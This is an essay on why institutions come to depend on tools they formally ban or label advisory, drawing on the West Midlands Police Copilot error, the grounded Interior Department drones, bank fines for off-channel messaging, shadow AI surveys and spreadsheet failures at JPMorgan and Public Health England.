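# Institutions that depend on technology they officially distrust

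## What it means to depend on a tool without trusting it

Institutions often depend on technology that they officially distrust. A police force, a ministry or a bank may ban a tool, restrict it or label its output "advisory" while its staff keep using it to get through ordinary work. Official distrust here means a formal act that limits a technology's role, whatever individual employees think of it. Auditors, courts and legislators usually start from an institution's stated position, so they may miss what its work depends on.

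West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, is a small example. In October 2025 its officers gave the city's safety advisory group, a panel that advises on large public events, a written report on the risks of admitting fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. On 6 January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee of the UK Parliament that his force "do not use AI" and that the error came from a Google search. Within a week he corrected this in writing, saying the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Evidence the force later gave the committee suggests the use was unauthorised, and the committee concluded that nobody had told Guildford of it before he testified. The acting chief constable who succeeded him suspended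 Copilot "until further notice", according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*.

The invented match shows that staff were using Copilot when their chief believed they were not. It does not show that the force depended on Copilot, since anyone can look up a past fixture in a public list. The advisory group had already decided on 16 October to exclude the away fans, so the invented match did not cause that decision.

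### Reliance, trust and distrust

Relying on a tool means acting on the assumption that it will work, whatever one believes about it, while trusting it means judging that the tool or its supplier deserves that reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, makes the same distinction: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". In its model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Presumably, someone may also rely on a system they think poorly of because they have nothing else to use. But people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, so lasting reliance without trust needs explaining.

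In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting other people from merely relying on them. She imagines a local shop after someone has deliberately poisoned food on its shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy there, relying on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit. They no longer rely on other people's good will, which for Baier is what turns reliance into trust. Trust can be betrayed, but Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would at most have been disappointed if he had slept in one day. On this view nobody can trust software in the full sense, because it bears no one good or ill will, though people can trust or distrust the company that supplies it.

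Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that commitment distinguishes trust from mere reliance. By her definitions, quoted in *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022), a person trusts someone to do a thing if she believes that he is committed to it and relies on him to keep the commitment; she distrusts him if she believes in the commitment but does not rely on him. Distrust is therefore more than the absence of trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a worker who always brings too much lunch. A colleague who counts on the leftovers relies on him, but neither trusts nor distrusts him to provide them, because he has promised nothing. Similarly, an office that has never considered a tool merely lacks a view of it, whereas one that bans the tool or labels it "advisory" has made a judgement about it.

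But if distrust includes not relying, as Hawley defines it, nobody can rely on what they distrust. Tallant's counterexample is a host, Elizabeth, who has ordered food for a work dinner that may decide her promotion. When it is too late to find another caterer, she learns that the company is sincere but incompetent. She goes on relying on it, and Hawley's account wrongly implies that she still trusts it. Tallant revises the definition by asking what Elizabeth would expect if she were deciding afresh. Kelsall also takes reliance out of the definition, so that one can trust people one never relies on. Both changes let trust and reliance vary separately, as any description of these institutions requires. Many of them are in Elizabeth's position, having chosen a tool, changed their minds about it, and found that the losses from giving it up would be too great.

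### Dependence as the cost of withdrawal

Dependence is that cost. Suppose a tool vanished tomorrow: what work would stop, slow down or get worse? Suppose instead that it vanished in six months, after fair warning: what would the institution still lose? Let W be the value of the work done with the tool, and S(t) the value of the work that the institution could do without it after a notice period t. Dependence at that notice is then

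D(t) = W − S(t)

Longer notice of losing a tool normally raises S, because the institution can buy a substitute, hire people or relearn an old method. If an office's D is large with one day's notice but almost zero with six months', it has a problem with outages. If D is still large with six months' notice, the alternatives are gone. A tool with a small D in both cases is a convenience, however often people use it, so counts of users or log-ins are poor measures of dependence.

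When an institution actually stops using a tool it distrusts, there is a rare chance to see what it loses. In October 2019 the US Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800 drones for fear of Chinese surveillance (Barrett, 2019, *The U.S. Interior Department Has Grounded Its Fleet of 800 Drones*). By then the department had "grown heavily reliant on drones" to monitor public land, survey dams and respond to disasters, according to Claims Journal's *Interior Department Grounds Chinese-Made Drones, Citing Security Fears* (2020). Ten months after the grounding, DroneXL's *Trump ban on Chinese-made drone parts increases risk wildfires* (2020) described an internal memo in which the department's aviation office estimated that the department would carry out only a quarter of the controlled burning (small fires set to remove fuel for wildfires) that it would otherwise have done.

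*Trump ban on Chinese drone parts risks worsening wildfires* explains that controlled burns were exempt from the grounding, but a purchasing freeze stopped the department from buying 17 new fire-starting drones. The memo's estimate therefore reflects the growth the department gave up more than the loss of a tool it already had, and the office that wrote the memo may have had a stake in the answer. Some burns went ahead with firefighters risking their lives in crewed aircraft, which a count of completed burns would have missed, so a withdrawal test has to look at quality as well as output. Auditors don't need to wait for a ban to run such a test, since they can use a planned outage on a smaller scale.

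A withdrawal test can also miss the harm done by a failure that nobody notices. Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, without the crew intervening, before it ran aground. If the system had visibly shut down, the crew would presumably have navigated by other means. An institution may therefore lose little when a tool is openly withdrawn but a great deal when it fails unnoticed, and the second loss depends on how closely people monitor the tool.

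Official trust in a tool and dependence on it vary independently. The Interior Department has both trusted and distrusted its drones. In July 2019, after 15 months of testing, the department published a 53-page report recommending special versions of two drones made by the Chinese company DJI, according to International Fire Fighter's *DOI makes it official most of its drones are grounded*. Three months later, the department's whole fleet was grounded.

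| | The work suffers without the tool | The work hardly suffers without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Officially trusted** | Interior Department drones in the summer of 2019 | Automatic controllers that paper mills installed and some operators rejected, an example from Lee and See |
| **Officially distrusted** | The department's drones after October 2019 | Copilot at West Midlands Police after its suspension, at least for looking up past fixtures |

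The grounding order immediately withdrew official trust in the drones, but the institution still depended on them because the land needed monitoring and the dams needed surveys.

### Why rules and work come apart

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a lasting separation between an organisation's formal rules and its actual work. Brunsson's *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) builds on Meyer and Rowan's (1977) idea that formal structures often do more to signal that an organisation shares outsiders' values than to coordinate its work. A hospital, school or ministry needs money and permission from outsiders, who look for proper procedures. But general procedures fit particular jobs badly. An organisation that enforced them to the letter would work worse, and one that openly dropped them would lose support, so it keeps the rules and leaves its staff to sort out the work among themselves.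 Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, traces decoupling to a conflict between outside norms and the demands of the task, or between the outside norms themselves.

Managers tend to inspect the work only as a formality, because a close look would put the gap between rule and use on record. Outside bodies often accept the paperwork in good faith. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, and the people doing the informal work may be the institution's most committed staff. If the theory is right, the institutions with the widest gap should also keep the poorest records of it.

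Brunsson adds that organisations produce talk and decisions as well as goods and services, and can satisfy different audiences with each. He describes a city government whose leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 investments before an election. A few weeks after the election, the school was next to last. The budget then included two projects from the top of the new list and two from the bottom, but the following year the city built only a town hall. Each group of supporters had received at least a place on a list. Brunsson writes, "Production in one direction is facilitated by a compensating ideology in another direction". Similarly, a public ban on a technology may make it easier to keep using it, because the ban satisfies the critics.

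It is unclear how widely Brunsson's theory applies. He based it on studies of Swedish municipalities, where elected parties exist partly to disagree, whereas a police force or an army has a single chain of command. He would answer that no individual needs to be inconsistent, since departments with some independence can act at odds with one another without anyone planning it. He also does not treat the result as a defect. Government Executive's *Organizational Hypocrisy* (2006), written after the failures in the US government's response to Hurricane Katrina, reports his view that hypocrisy might be the only way organisations can operate.

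A policy can also fail while everyone follows it. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* argues that growing pressure for accountability has made a gap between means and ends more common, and more consequential, than the gap between policy and practice. For example, a caseworker who must approve each computer recommendation might approve them all without time to question any. The caseworker has complied with the rule, but it no longer protects the people whose cases it covers.

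### When distrustful reliance is sound

Relying on something one distrusts is not in itself a fault, and businesses have done it for centuries. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so a clerk who alters a single entry leaves the totals unequal. Separating duties means that one person approves a payment, another sends it, and a third compares the books with the bank statement, so a thief needs an accomplice. Neither safeguard depends on trusting the clerk. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) makes a related point against Baier, who wrote that she trusts her plumber not to sabotage the job. It argues that this is not trust, because she can complain, warn her neighbours and refuse to hire him again.

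An institution can also depend on a machine without trusting it, provided it can check the machine's output properly. The check has to draw on something other than the machine itself; asking the same chatbot a second time is a weak test of its first answer. It also has to come early enough to prevent harm. Finally, the checker needs the power to reject the output and some way to carry on without it. Dependence undermines this last condition, because a reviewer whose office cannot function without the tool cannot reject much of what it produces.

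Checking must also increase as reliance grows. In a hypothetical office, a tool drafts 20 assessments a day, and 5 per cent of them contain a serious error. A reviewer with 200 minutes a day spends ten minutes on each draft and catches nine errors in ten, so one error gets through every ten days. The office then raises the volume to 200 drafts a day but keeps the same reviewer and the same written procedure. The reviewer now has one minute for each draft and catches three errors in ten. Seven errors get through each day, seventy times as many as before.

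Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. An institution whose checks exist only on paper has given up supervision without first judging the tool trustworthy, which might have justified doing so. West Midlands Police had an intelligence structure that could have validated its October report. Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the material never passed through that structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The missing check mattered well beyond Copilot, because besides the invented match Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies, several of which exaggerated what Dutch police and official Dutch reports had described.

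Checks also have to address what the institution distrusts. The police suspended Copilot because its outputs could be false, and a person can catch false outputs by comparing each answer with a reliable record. The Interior Department distrusted its drones because of where they came from. According to Claims Journal, the Homeland Security Department had warned that Chinese-made drones could transmit sensitive data and video to third parties, and examining the aerial pictures more carefully would not reduce that risk. An institution that distrusts a supplier needs to control what the device can send, inspect its software, and have a second source in case it has to drop the first.

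### Four routes to the gap

An institution can come to depend on technology it officially distrusts in several ways, and each leaves a different trace. Staff may use a tool that nobody authorised, a practice known as shadow IT or, for AI, shadow AI, which doesn't appear in official records. This happened at West Midlands Police, though it has not been proven that the force depended on the tool. Staff may also build their own spreadsheets, scripts and software agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out). Managers may know about this informal automation and welcome it, but no central register lists it.

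An institution can include an advisory tool on every list and still overlook its dependence on it, because the paperwork misstates the tool's influence. Staff are free to reject its scores but do so too rarely for that freedom to matter. Dependence is most visible when an institution bans a tool but keeps using it through exemptions, delays or non-compliance, as the Interior Department did for its controlled burns and the US Defense Department did with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. A ban can also lead to unapproved use if staff who lose an approved product keep using it through private accounts.

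## Why staff use forbidden tools and managers let them

Unapproved use can start with one employee who is behind on a deadline and end with an office that cannot meet its targets within the rules. In a hypothetical benefits office, ten caseworkers each write 20 letters a day. The ministry forbids AI chatbots and provides a library of standard paragraphs, which is slower to use. Six caseworkers start using a chatbot on their own phones and write 30 letters a day. The office's average rises to 26, and the following year the ministry makes 26 the target. The four caseworkers who obeyed the rule still write 20, so they now fall six letters short every day.

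Those four now have a reason to use the chatbot too, and once they do, the office writes 300 letters a day. Suppose two people then leave and the ministry does not replace them, because the remaining eight, at 30 letters each, still write 240 a day, more than the 200 that ten people wrote without the chatbot. If the ministry then enforced its ban, the eight would write only 160. The office has come to depend on a tool that the ministry never approved, without anyone having decided that it should.

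Surveys support the early steps of this loop. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) traces older forms of shadow IT to business units that need tools faster than central IT can supply them. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) likewise points to slow procurement in public agencies, when free AI tools are available at once. In a survey of 6,000 employees by the computer maker Lenovo, 22 per cent of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. In a survey by the IT supplier TrustedTech, reported in Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, more than half of respondents estimated that AI saved them at least three hours a week. The least documented step is the rise in targets, though any office that budgets from last year's output will raise them without meaning to.

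### When breaking the rule pays

A simple model shows why neither the worker nor the manager needs to be reckless for this to happen. Let g be what the worker gains each week by using the forbidden tool instead of the approved one, p the chance in any week of being caught and punished, and F the cost of the punishment. The worker uses the tool when

g > p × F

Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden tool saves a worker time worth $100 a week, and that each week the worker has a 0.5 per cent chance of being punished by losing an $8,000 bonus. The expected penalty is $40 a week, so the worker uses the tool. If the employer trebled its checks, the expected penalty would rise to $120 and the worker would stop. But if the employer had raised its targets before trebling its checks, so that obeying the rule lost the worker another $60 a week in performance pay, the tool would be worth $160 a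 week and the worker would keep using it.

For the manager, let G be the unit's weekly gain from the tool, L the institution's expected weekly loss from leaks, errors and fines, and b the share of the blame that would fall on the manager. The manager tolerates the tool when

G > b × L

Suppose the tool adds $1,500 a week to the unit's output and carries a 0.1 per cent weekly chance of an incident that would cost the institution $4 million. The expected loss is $4,000 a week. A manager who would bear a tenth of the blame counts only $400 of that and allows the tool, although the institution is $2,500 a week worse off. The manager would benefit from enforcing the rule only if that share exceeded 37.5 per cent. This assumes the manager gets full credit for the unit's output. If higher managers share the credit as well as the blame, the manager's tolerance depends on how widely each is shared.

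When staff use a forbidden tool, their manager often gets little of the blame, because head office wrote the rule and someone else broke it. A manager who asks staff what they use can no longer claim ignorance, and so gets more of the blame. Managers therefore have a personal reason to inspect the work only as a formality, in addition to the institution's interest in leaving the gap between rule and practice unrecorded.

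A worker is also less likely to be punished when managers tolerate the tool or when many others use it. If a compliance office can handle five disciplinary cases a year, each offender's chance of facing one is one in two when there are ten offenders and one in 40 when there are 200. So two workplaces with the same rule and the same tool can develop opposite habits, depending on how many people broke the rule before anyone enforced it.

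Real employees do not calculate expected penalties, and some obey rules because they think they should. The model is useful mainly for its prediction that supervisors will know when staff use forbidden tools, will rarely stop them, and will often take part.

### Private messages at US banks

The best-documented case comes from American finance, because the firms admitted the facts. US rules require firms that deal in securities and derivatives to keep records of their business messages. The firms monitored and archived messages on approved systems and barred staff from doing business by personal text message or on apps such as WhatsApp, but staff did so anyway. Regulators call these messages "off-channel".

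JPMorgan was the first large case. On 17 December 2021 its securities arm agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees had often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm had kept none of those messages. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million the same day (CFTC 2021). JPMorgan had often not searched its employees' phones when investigators demanded documents in other cases. As a result, the SEC went without evidence for long periods and lost some of it permanently.

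The SEC then opened investigations across the industry. On 27 September 2022 it announced charges against 16 firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, which together agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion (SEC, 2022). On the same day the CFTC (2022) ordered 11 institutions to pay over $710 million. For the SEC's investigation, the 16 firms gathered messages from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders, and SEC staff found off-channel business at every firm.

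The CFTC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank NA and Wells Fargo Securities* (August 2023) reports that a check of 13 employees' phones found that all 13 had broken the bank's policy. Their messages showed that more than 100 colleagues, including many senior supervisors, had done the same. Those colleagues are stronger evidence of how far the practice had spread than the 13 are, because the 13 included senior people and nothing in the order suggests that they were chosen at random. If they had been a random sample, one could be 95 per cent confident that at least 79 per cent of comparable staff had broken the rule. In the CFTC's *In the Matter of U.S. Bank N.A* (2024), nearly all of 11 sampled employees had broken policy, and the bank paid $6 million.

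All three banks admitted that supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy had broken it themselves, and that the practice was "not hidden" inside the firm. The admissions are worded almost identically, as tends to happen in negotiated settlements, but the phone samples support them. The DI Wire's *SEC's Electronic Messaging Sweep is a Warning Shot* reports that after the CFTC told Bank of America that the head of a trading desk might be using unapproved methods, the desk head instructed three subordinates to delete messages and switch to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with automatic deletion turned on.

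That episode suggests that some staff may avoid an approved tool because somebody is watching it, and not only because it is slower. The same may be true of AI. In the TrustedTech survey, decision-makers were more likely than other staff to believe that their employer monitored AI use, and Help Net Security adds that some may avoid approved platforms for that reason. Making an approved tool faster will win back people who wanted speed, but not those who wanted privacy.

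The bank cases prove that texting was routine and openly tolerated at many firms over several years. Nobody measured what the banks would have lost if it had stopped, so the cases do not prove that the banks depended on it.

### What the fines changed

The SEC counts 95 actions over off-channel communications and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, according to its statement reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The CFTC had fined 27 institutions a total of $1.237 billion by the time of its $30 million order against a Canadian bank, according to FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce*. The two agencies' penalties total more than $3.5 billion.

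In the model's terms, the fines greatly increased L, the institution's expected loss, and gave senior managers a reason to shift more of the blame to the supervisors below them. Experts interviewed for *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) said that the campaign had boosted firms' efforts to comply and that the pressure had outlasted the large fines. However, effort is easier to observe than behaviour, and a firm can spend heavily on archiving software while its traders keep texting.

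The SEC has since changed its position on the campaign. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) dates the last major settlements to January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, and reports finding no similar SEC action by March 2026. That month, Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritize cases about off-channel messages alone (Nicodemus, 2026). In its April 2026 statement, the SEC called the earlier cases a misallocation of resources and said they had identified no direct harm to investors.

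That is a weak argument for leaving the practice alone, because an investigator would have needed the missing messages to establish harm. Uyeda and a fellow SEC commissioner, Hester Peirce, made a better one when they dissented from a settlement in September 2024. They argued that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance". The firm in that case, Qatalyst, had been working on the problem for at least 16 years. If even a diligent firm cannot follow a rule, firms will break it whatever the penalty, and the penalties will fall on them more or less at random.

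The rules remain in force. In June 2025 the SEC refused two more requests to soften past settlements, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Still in Regulators' Crosshairs* (2025). On 27 February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed the SEC's record-keeping charge against Arete Wealth Management to proceed. Arete had argued that the rule was too vague and that the whole industry broke it, but the judge replied that "the rules say what they say". FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined another firm $750,000 in January 2026. Sullivan (2026), in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, reports that FINRA's examiners still look for business on unapproved platforms. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, one of them meant to clarify or remove the disputed wording.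 Until the rules change, firms must obey a requirement that its main enforcer has publicly disparaged. The model predicts that supervisors will slowly go back to tolerating the texts.

### How common shadow AI is

The evidence on shadow AI consists mostly of what people admit in surveys, because nobody has searched thousands of phones for AI use. The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered about 48,000 people, drawn from representative research panels in each country, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Canale and Soulis report that 58 per cent of employees regularly used AI at work, more often with free public tools than with ones their employer provided. Some 44 per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it.

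Senior staff appear to be the heaviest users, as the bank cases suggest. In the TrustedTech survey, 65 per cent of decision-makers used unapproved AI tools, against 31 per cent of other employees. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) describes a survey for the software firm PagerDuty of 1,250 office workers at large companies, 81 per cent of whom believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. Seniority may not fully explain the gap, since managers also write more documents and attend more meetings, the work that chatbots do best.

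Butler, writing for Thomson Reuters, reports that 27 per cent of government professionals used tools their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34 per cent across all professions. Thomson Reuters sells AI products to the professionals it surveys. Public employees may be more careful, or they may be less willing to admit using such tools.

Published figures for staff use of unapproved AI range from about 20 per cent to almost 80, largely because the surveys measured different things. The highest comes from a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, cited by Canale and Soulis. A survey of firms that ban AI comes from *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, published by Section, a company that trains staff to use AI.

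| Survey | What it counted | Among whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, in Butler | Use of AI tools the organisation has not sanctioned | Government professionals | 27% |
| Lenovo, in HRD | AI use outside the IT department's oversight | Employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff | 20–33% |
| Section | "Regular" use of AI | Knowledge workers at firms that ban it | 43% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | AI use that breaks the employer's policies | Employees in many countries | 44% |
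| TrustedTech, in Help Net Security | Use of unapproved AI tools | Decision-makers | 65% |
| PagerDuty, in Janke | Having used AI at work while believing it was not permitted | Office workers at firms with revenue of $500 million or more | 66% |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, in Canale and Soulis | Bringing one's own AI tools to work | People who use AI at work | 78% |

Workers who bring their own AI tools to work break no rule if their employer has no rule about them. The 78 per cent is a share of AI users, who made up 75 per cent of the knowledge workers in that study, so it amounts to about 59 per cent of knowledge workers. PagerDuty's question includes anyone who has done it even once. Janke gives the 66 per cent as a share of all office workers in one place and as a share of those who have used AI in another, so it is hard to compare with other figures.

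Most of these surveys come from companies that sell AI tools, training or IT services, and a high figure helps them sell. Employees who fear discipline, however, have a reason to deny breaking rules, and only some survey methods protect those who admit it. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues deserves the most weight because a university team led the design, data collection and analysis, the sample was large, and the question was about breaking policy. But the consulting firm KPMG collaborated on the study, and the data are nearly two years old, a long time for a technology that has spread so quickly. The Thomson Reuters figure is useful mainly for comparing government with other professions. The TrustedTech figures on senior staff are weak evidence on their own, but the bank investigations found the same pattern on people's phones. Together, the surveys suggest that between a quarter and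 a half of office employees have used AI outside their employer's rules. None of them measures how much work would stop if those employees gave it up.

### What bans do to use

Bans appear to reduce AI use, although vendors, including Section, often conclude from such figures that they do not work. In Section's own data, 43 per cent of knowledge workers at firms that ban AI use it regularly, compared with 64 per cent at firms that have no stated position. "Regularly" includes people who use it less than once a week. About 23 per cent use it at least weekly under a ban, including about 6 per cent who use it daily, compared with at least 33 per cent using it weekly where the employer has no stated position. On either measure, use is about a third lower at the firms with bans.

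The true effect of bans could be smaller or larger than a simple comparison of firms with and without them suggests. Employees under a ban have more reason to hide their AI use, which would make bans look more effective than they are. But Section also found a lot of forbidden use in healthcare and finance. If firms tend to impose bans where staff are keenest on AI, the comparison would understate the effect. Before-and-after evidence, like that made possible by Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023, would be more convincing.

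In the TrustedTech survey, nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI even if it was against the rules and they might be disciplined. Among PagerDuty's respondents who had used AI outside company policy, 48 per cent had faced formal consequences such as warnings. If that is accurate, detection is much more common than in the illustration above, and workers carry on because a warning matters little to them compared with the time they save.

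Bans also change the kind of use that remains. Only 23 per cent of AI users at the firms in Section's data that banned AI or said nothing about it had a paid tool, and free tools often give the employer less control over its data. Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Suppose a ban cuts the number of users by a third, but each remaining user becomes 50 per cent more likely to leak something because they have moved to a free chatbot on a private phone. The expected number of leaks stays the same. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model of staff who bring their own AI to work, in which prohibition leaves risk close to its original level. This result depends on the values the model's designers chose for leaks and compliance, and a firm with good monitoring might do better.

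A better approved tool reduces g, the advantage of the forbidden tool over the approved one, for everyone at once and without anyone having to be caught. It also makes the rules easier to obey for staff whose targets have already risen. But to provide such a tool, the employer has to accept that the work now depends on AI, which a ban allows it to deny.

### Whether staff know the rules

Much of this use might be more innocent, since people may break rules they have never heard of. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 40 per cent of respondents in the study by Gillespie and colleagues said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. About 14 per cent of TrustedTech's respondents used AI tools without knowing whether their employer had approved them. Section found that 26 per cent of companies had no stated position on AI. In the model, a worker who knows of no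 rule expects no penalty and will use any tool that helps.

More people admit breaking their employer's policy on AI use (44 per cent) than say their workplace has one (40 per cent). This may be because the questions went to different groups. Employees can also break a general rule on confidential data at a workplace with no AI policy, and some may not have realised they had done so until a surveyor asked.

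Ignorance of the rules does not explain other evidence well. In a PagerDuty survey, two-thirds of respondents said they had used AI while believing it was not permitted, and 86 per cent believed their company had a formal AI policy. If ignorance were the main cause, senior staff should break the rules least, because they help to write them. It is less clear why 61 per cent avoided revealing their use. People hide AI use because they fear breaking a rule, but also because they fear colleagues will think less of their work. A third of the AI users in the PagerDuty survey said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from their managers.

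Ignorance can't explain the bank cases, at least for the supervisors, who were responsible for carrying out the policy they were breaking. Arete could argue that the federal rule was vague, but its own policy against texting was clear, and the judge noted that the sellers knew about it. Gary Gensler, who ran the SEC during the campaign, described hundreds of people "blowing right past" their own firms' rules.

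Ignorance therefore probably explains much of the AI use at firms that have said nothing, but little of it where a ban is well known. The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A manager who gains from the tool has no reason to clarify the rule, because a vague rule lets the work go on and leaves the employee to take the blame if something goes wrong. An employer can find out which explanation applies by stating the rule plainly, offering an approved tool that does the same job, and seeing who still uses the forbidden one.

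## Spreadsheets, scripts and agents built outside approval

A ban on chatbots does not cover the tools employees build with approved software. In a hypothetical housing office, a clerk spends two hours every Friday matching rent payments from a bank file against a list of tenants. She writes a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, that does the job in five minutes. The macro breaks no rule, and her manager is pleased with it.

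Four colleagues copy the macro, and each adapts it for a different district. The finance department starts taking its monthly totals from the five spreadsheets, and the legal team uses them to decide which tenants get a warning letter. A year after the clerk leaves, the bank changes the layout of its file, the macro skips every payment made by standing order, and tenants who have paid receive warnings. The legal team doesn't know that a macro produces its list, and the office's software register lists only the spreadsheet program.

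At first, losing the macro would have meant two extra hours of work a week for the office. Its dependence then grew because more work came to use the output and fewer people remembered how to do the matching by hand. Nobody sought approval, since no single step was large enough to need it.

### JPMorgan's hand-copied risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. One of its safeguards was value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on an ordinary bad day. If the daily VaR at 95 per cent confidence is $100 million, losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in 20.

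In January 2012 the office adopted a new VaR model, built by an analyst in London. The bank's task force, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, found that the model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. While colleagues were reviewing the model, the trader to whom the analyst reported emailed him to keep up the pressure. According to the Senate investigation quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the analyst also operated the model, which cut the calculated risk by half overnight. The office had been exceeding its VaR limit, so it welcomed the lower figure.

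The task force also found an error in one of the formulas. To measure how far a rate had moved, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. It therefore counted a move from 100 to 110 as about 4.8 per cent (10/210) instead of about 9.5 per cent (10/105). Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every change the formula measured and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from this mistake.

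The bank's Model Review Group, which checks models before the bank uses them, had seen the spreadsheets and described the process in writing as "error prone" and "not easily scalable", ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) reports. The group approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. Anyone who read the approval would have thought automation was in hand, but nobody checked whether the office had done it, and the bank relied on the process every day.

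The spreadsheets were only one cause of the loss. Traders chose the positions, and a risk manager dismissed another model's estimate that the bank could lose $6.3 billion. But the value at risk (VaR) figure was too low, which removed a reason to stop. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's chief regulator, called the way the bank had introduced the VaR model "shocking", according to Insider Monkey.

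### The cases Public Health England lost

In 2020 Public Health England (PHE), the agency that counted England's COVID-19 cases, used Excel spreadsheets to transfer laboratory results to its central system. According to BBC News' *Excel* (2020), the laboratories sent their results as plain text files, and an automatic process gathered them into Excel templates for upload. PHE's developers had chosen an old file format, XLS, which limited each template to about 65,000 rows.

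As testing increased in September, some files grew too large to load. In a statement reported in UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*, PHE blamed files that exceeded a maximum size, and officials denied that the old format was the cause. The two accounts differ on the format, but in both, a spreadsheet step had a limit and no alarm stopped the process when files exceeded it.

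PHE discovered the problem on the night of 2 October. Over eight days its published figures had left out 15,841 positive results, about three-quarters of which should have appeared in the last three days. Everyone who tested positive had received their result, but the contact tracers had not received these cases and so had not asked these people whom they might have infected. The Labour Party, then in opposition, estimated that up to 48,000 contacts might have gone untraced, according to Pulse's *Nearly 50k Covid contacts untraced amid PHE ‘technical issue’*. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament on 5 October that the chief medical officer's assessment of the epidemic had not substantially changed (*Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*).

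Hancock described the fault as a failure in the "automated transfer" of files from the laboratories to PHE's data systems. This was accurate but left out the spreadsheets, and it is presumably how the process looked to the people who depended on it. They believed they had a complete daily count. To check this, someone would have had to compare the number of positive results the laboratories sent each day with the number that reached the contact tracers.

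Pulse reports that the government had already decided in July to replace what it called a "legacy system". The replacement was still unfinished in October, so PHE kept the spreadsheets and split the large files into smaller ones. The process had just failed publicly, but PHE apparently had no other way to load the results.

JPMorgan's reviewers knew about the spreadsheets, and PHE's developers had built theirs as part of their job, so neither tool was secret. But the knowledge stayed with the people closest to the work. More senior staff relied on the descriptions "approved model" and "automated transfer", which made the processes sound more reliable than they were.

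### Which bank rules cover such tools

Banks have the most developed rules on home-made calculation. The 2011 US guidance on model risk (the harm that wrong or misused models can do) described spreadsheets and other user-developed applications as "particularly prone to model risk". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, kept that wording in the version it adopted, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). The FDIC (2005) had earlier given the example of an ordinary spreadsheet that many banks used to calculate how much to set aside for bad loans. A bank might not think of this spreadsheet as a model, but its output went directly into the bank's published accounts.

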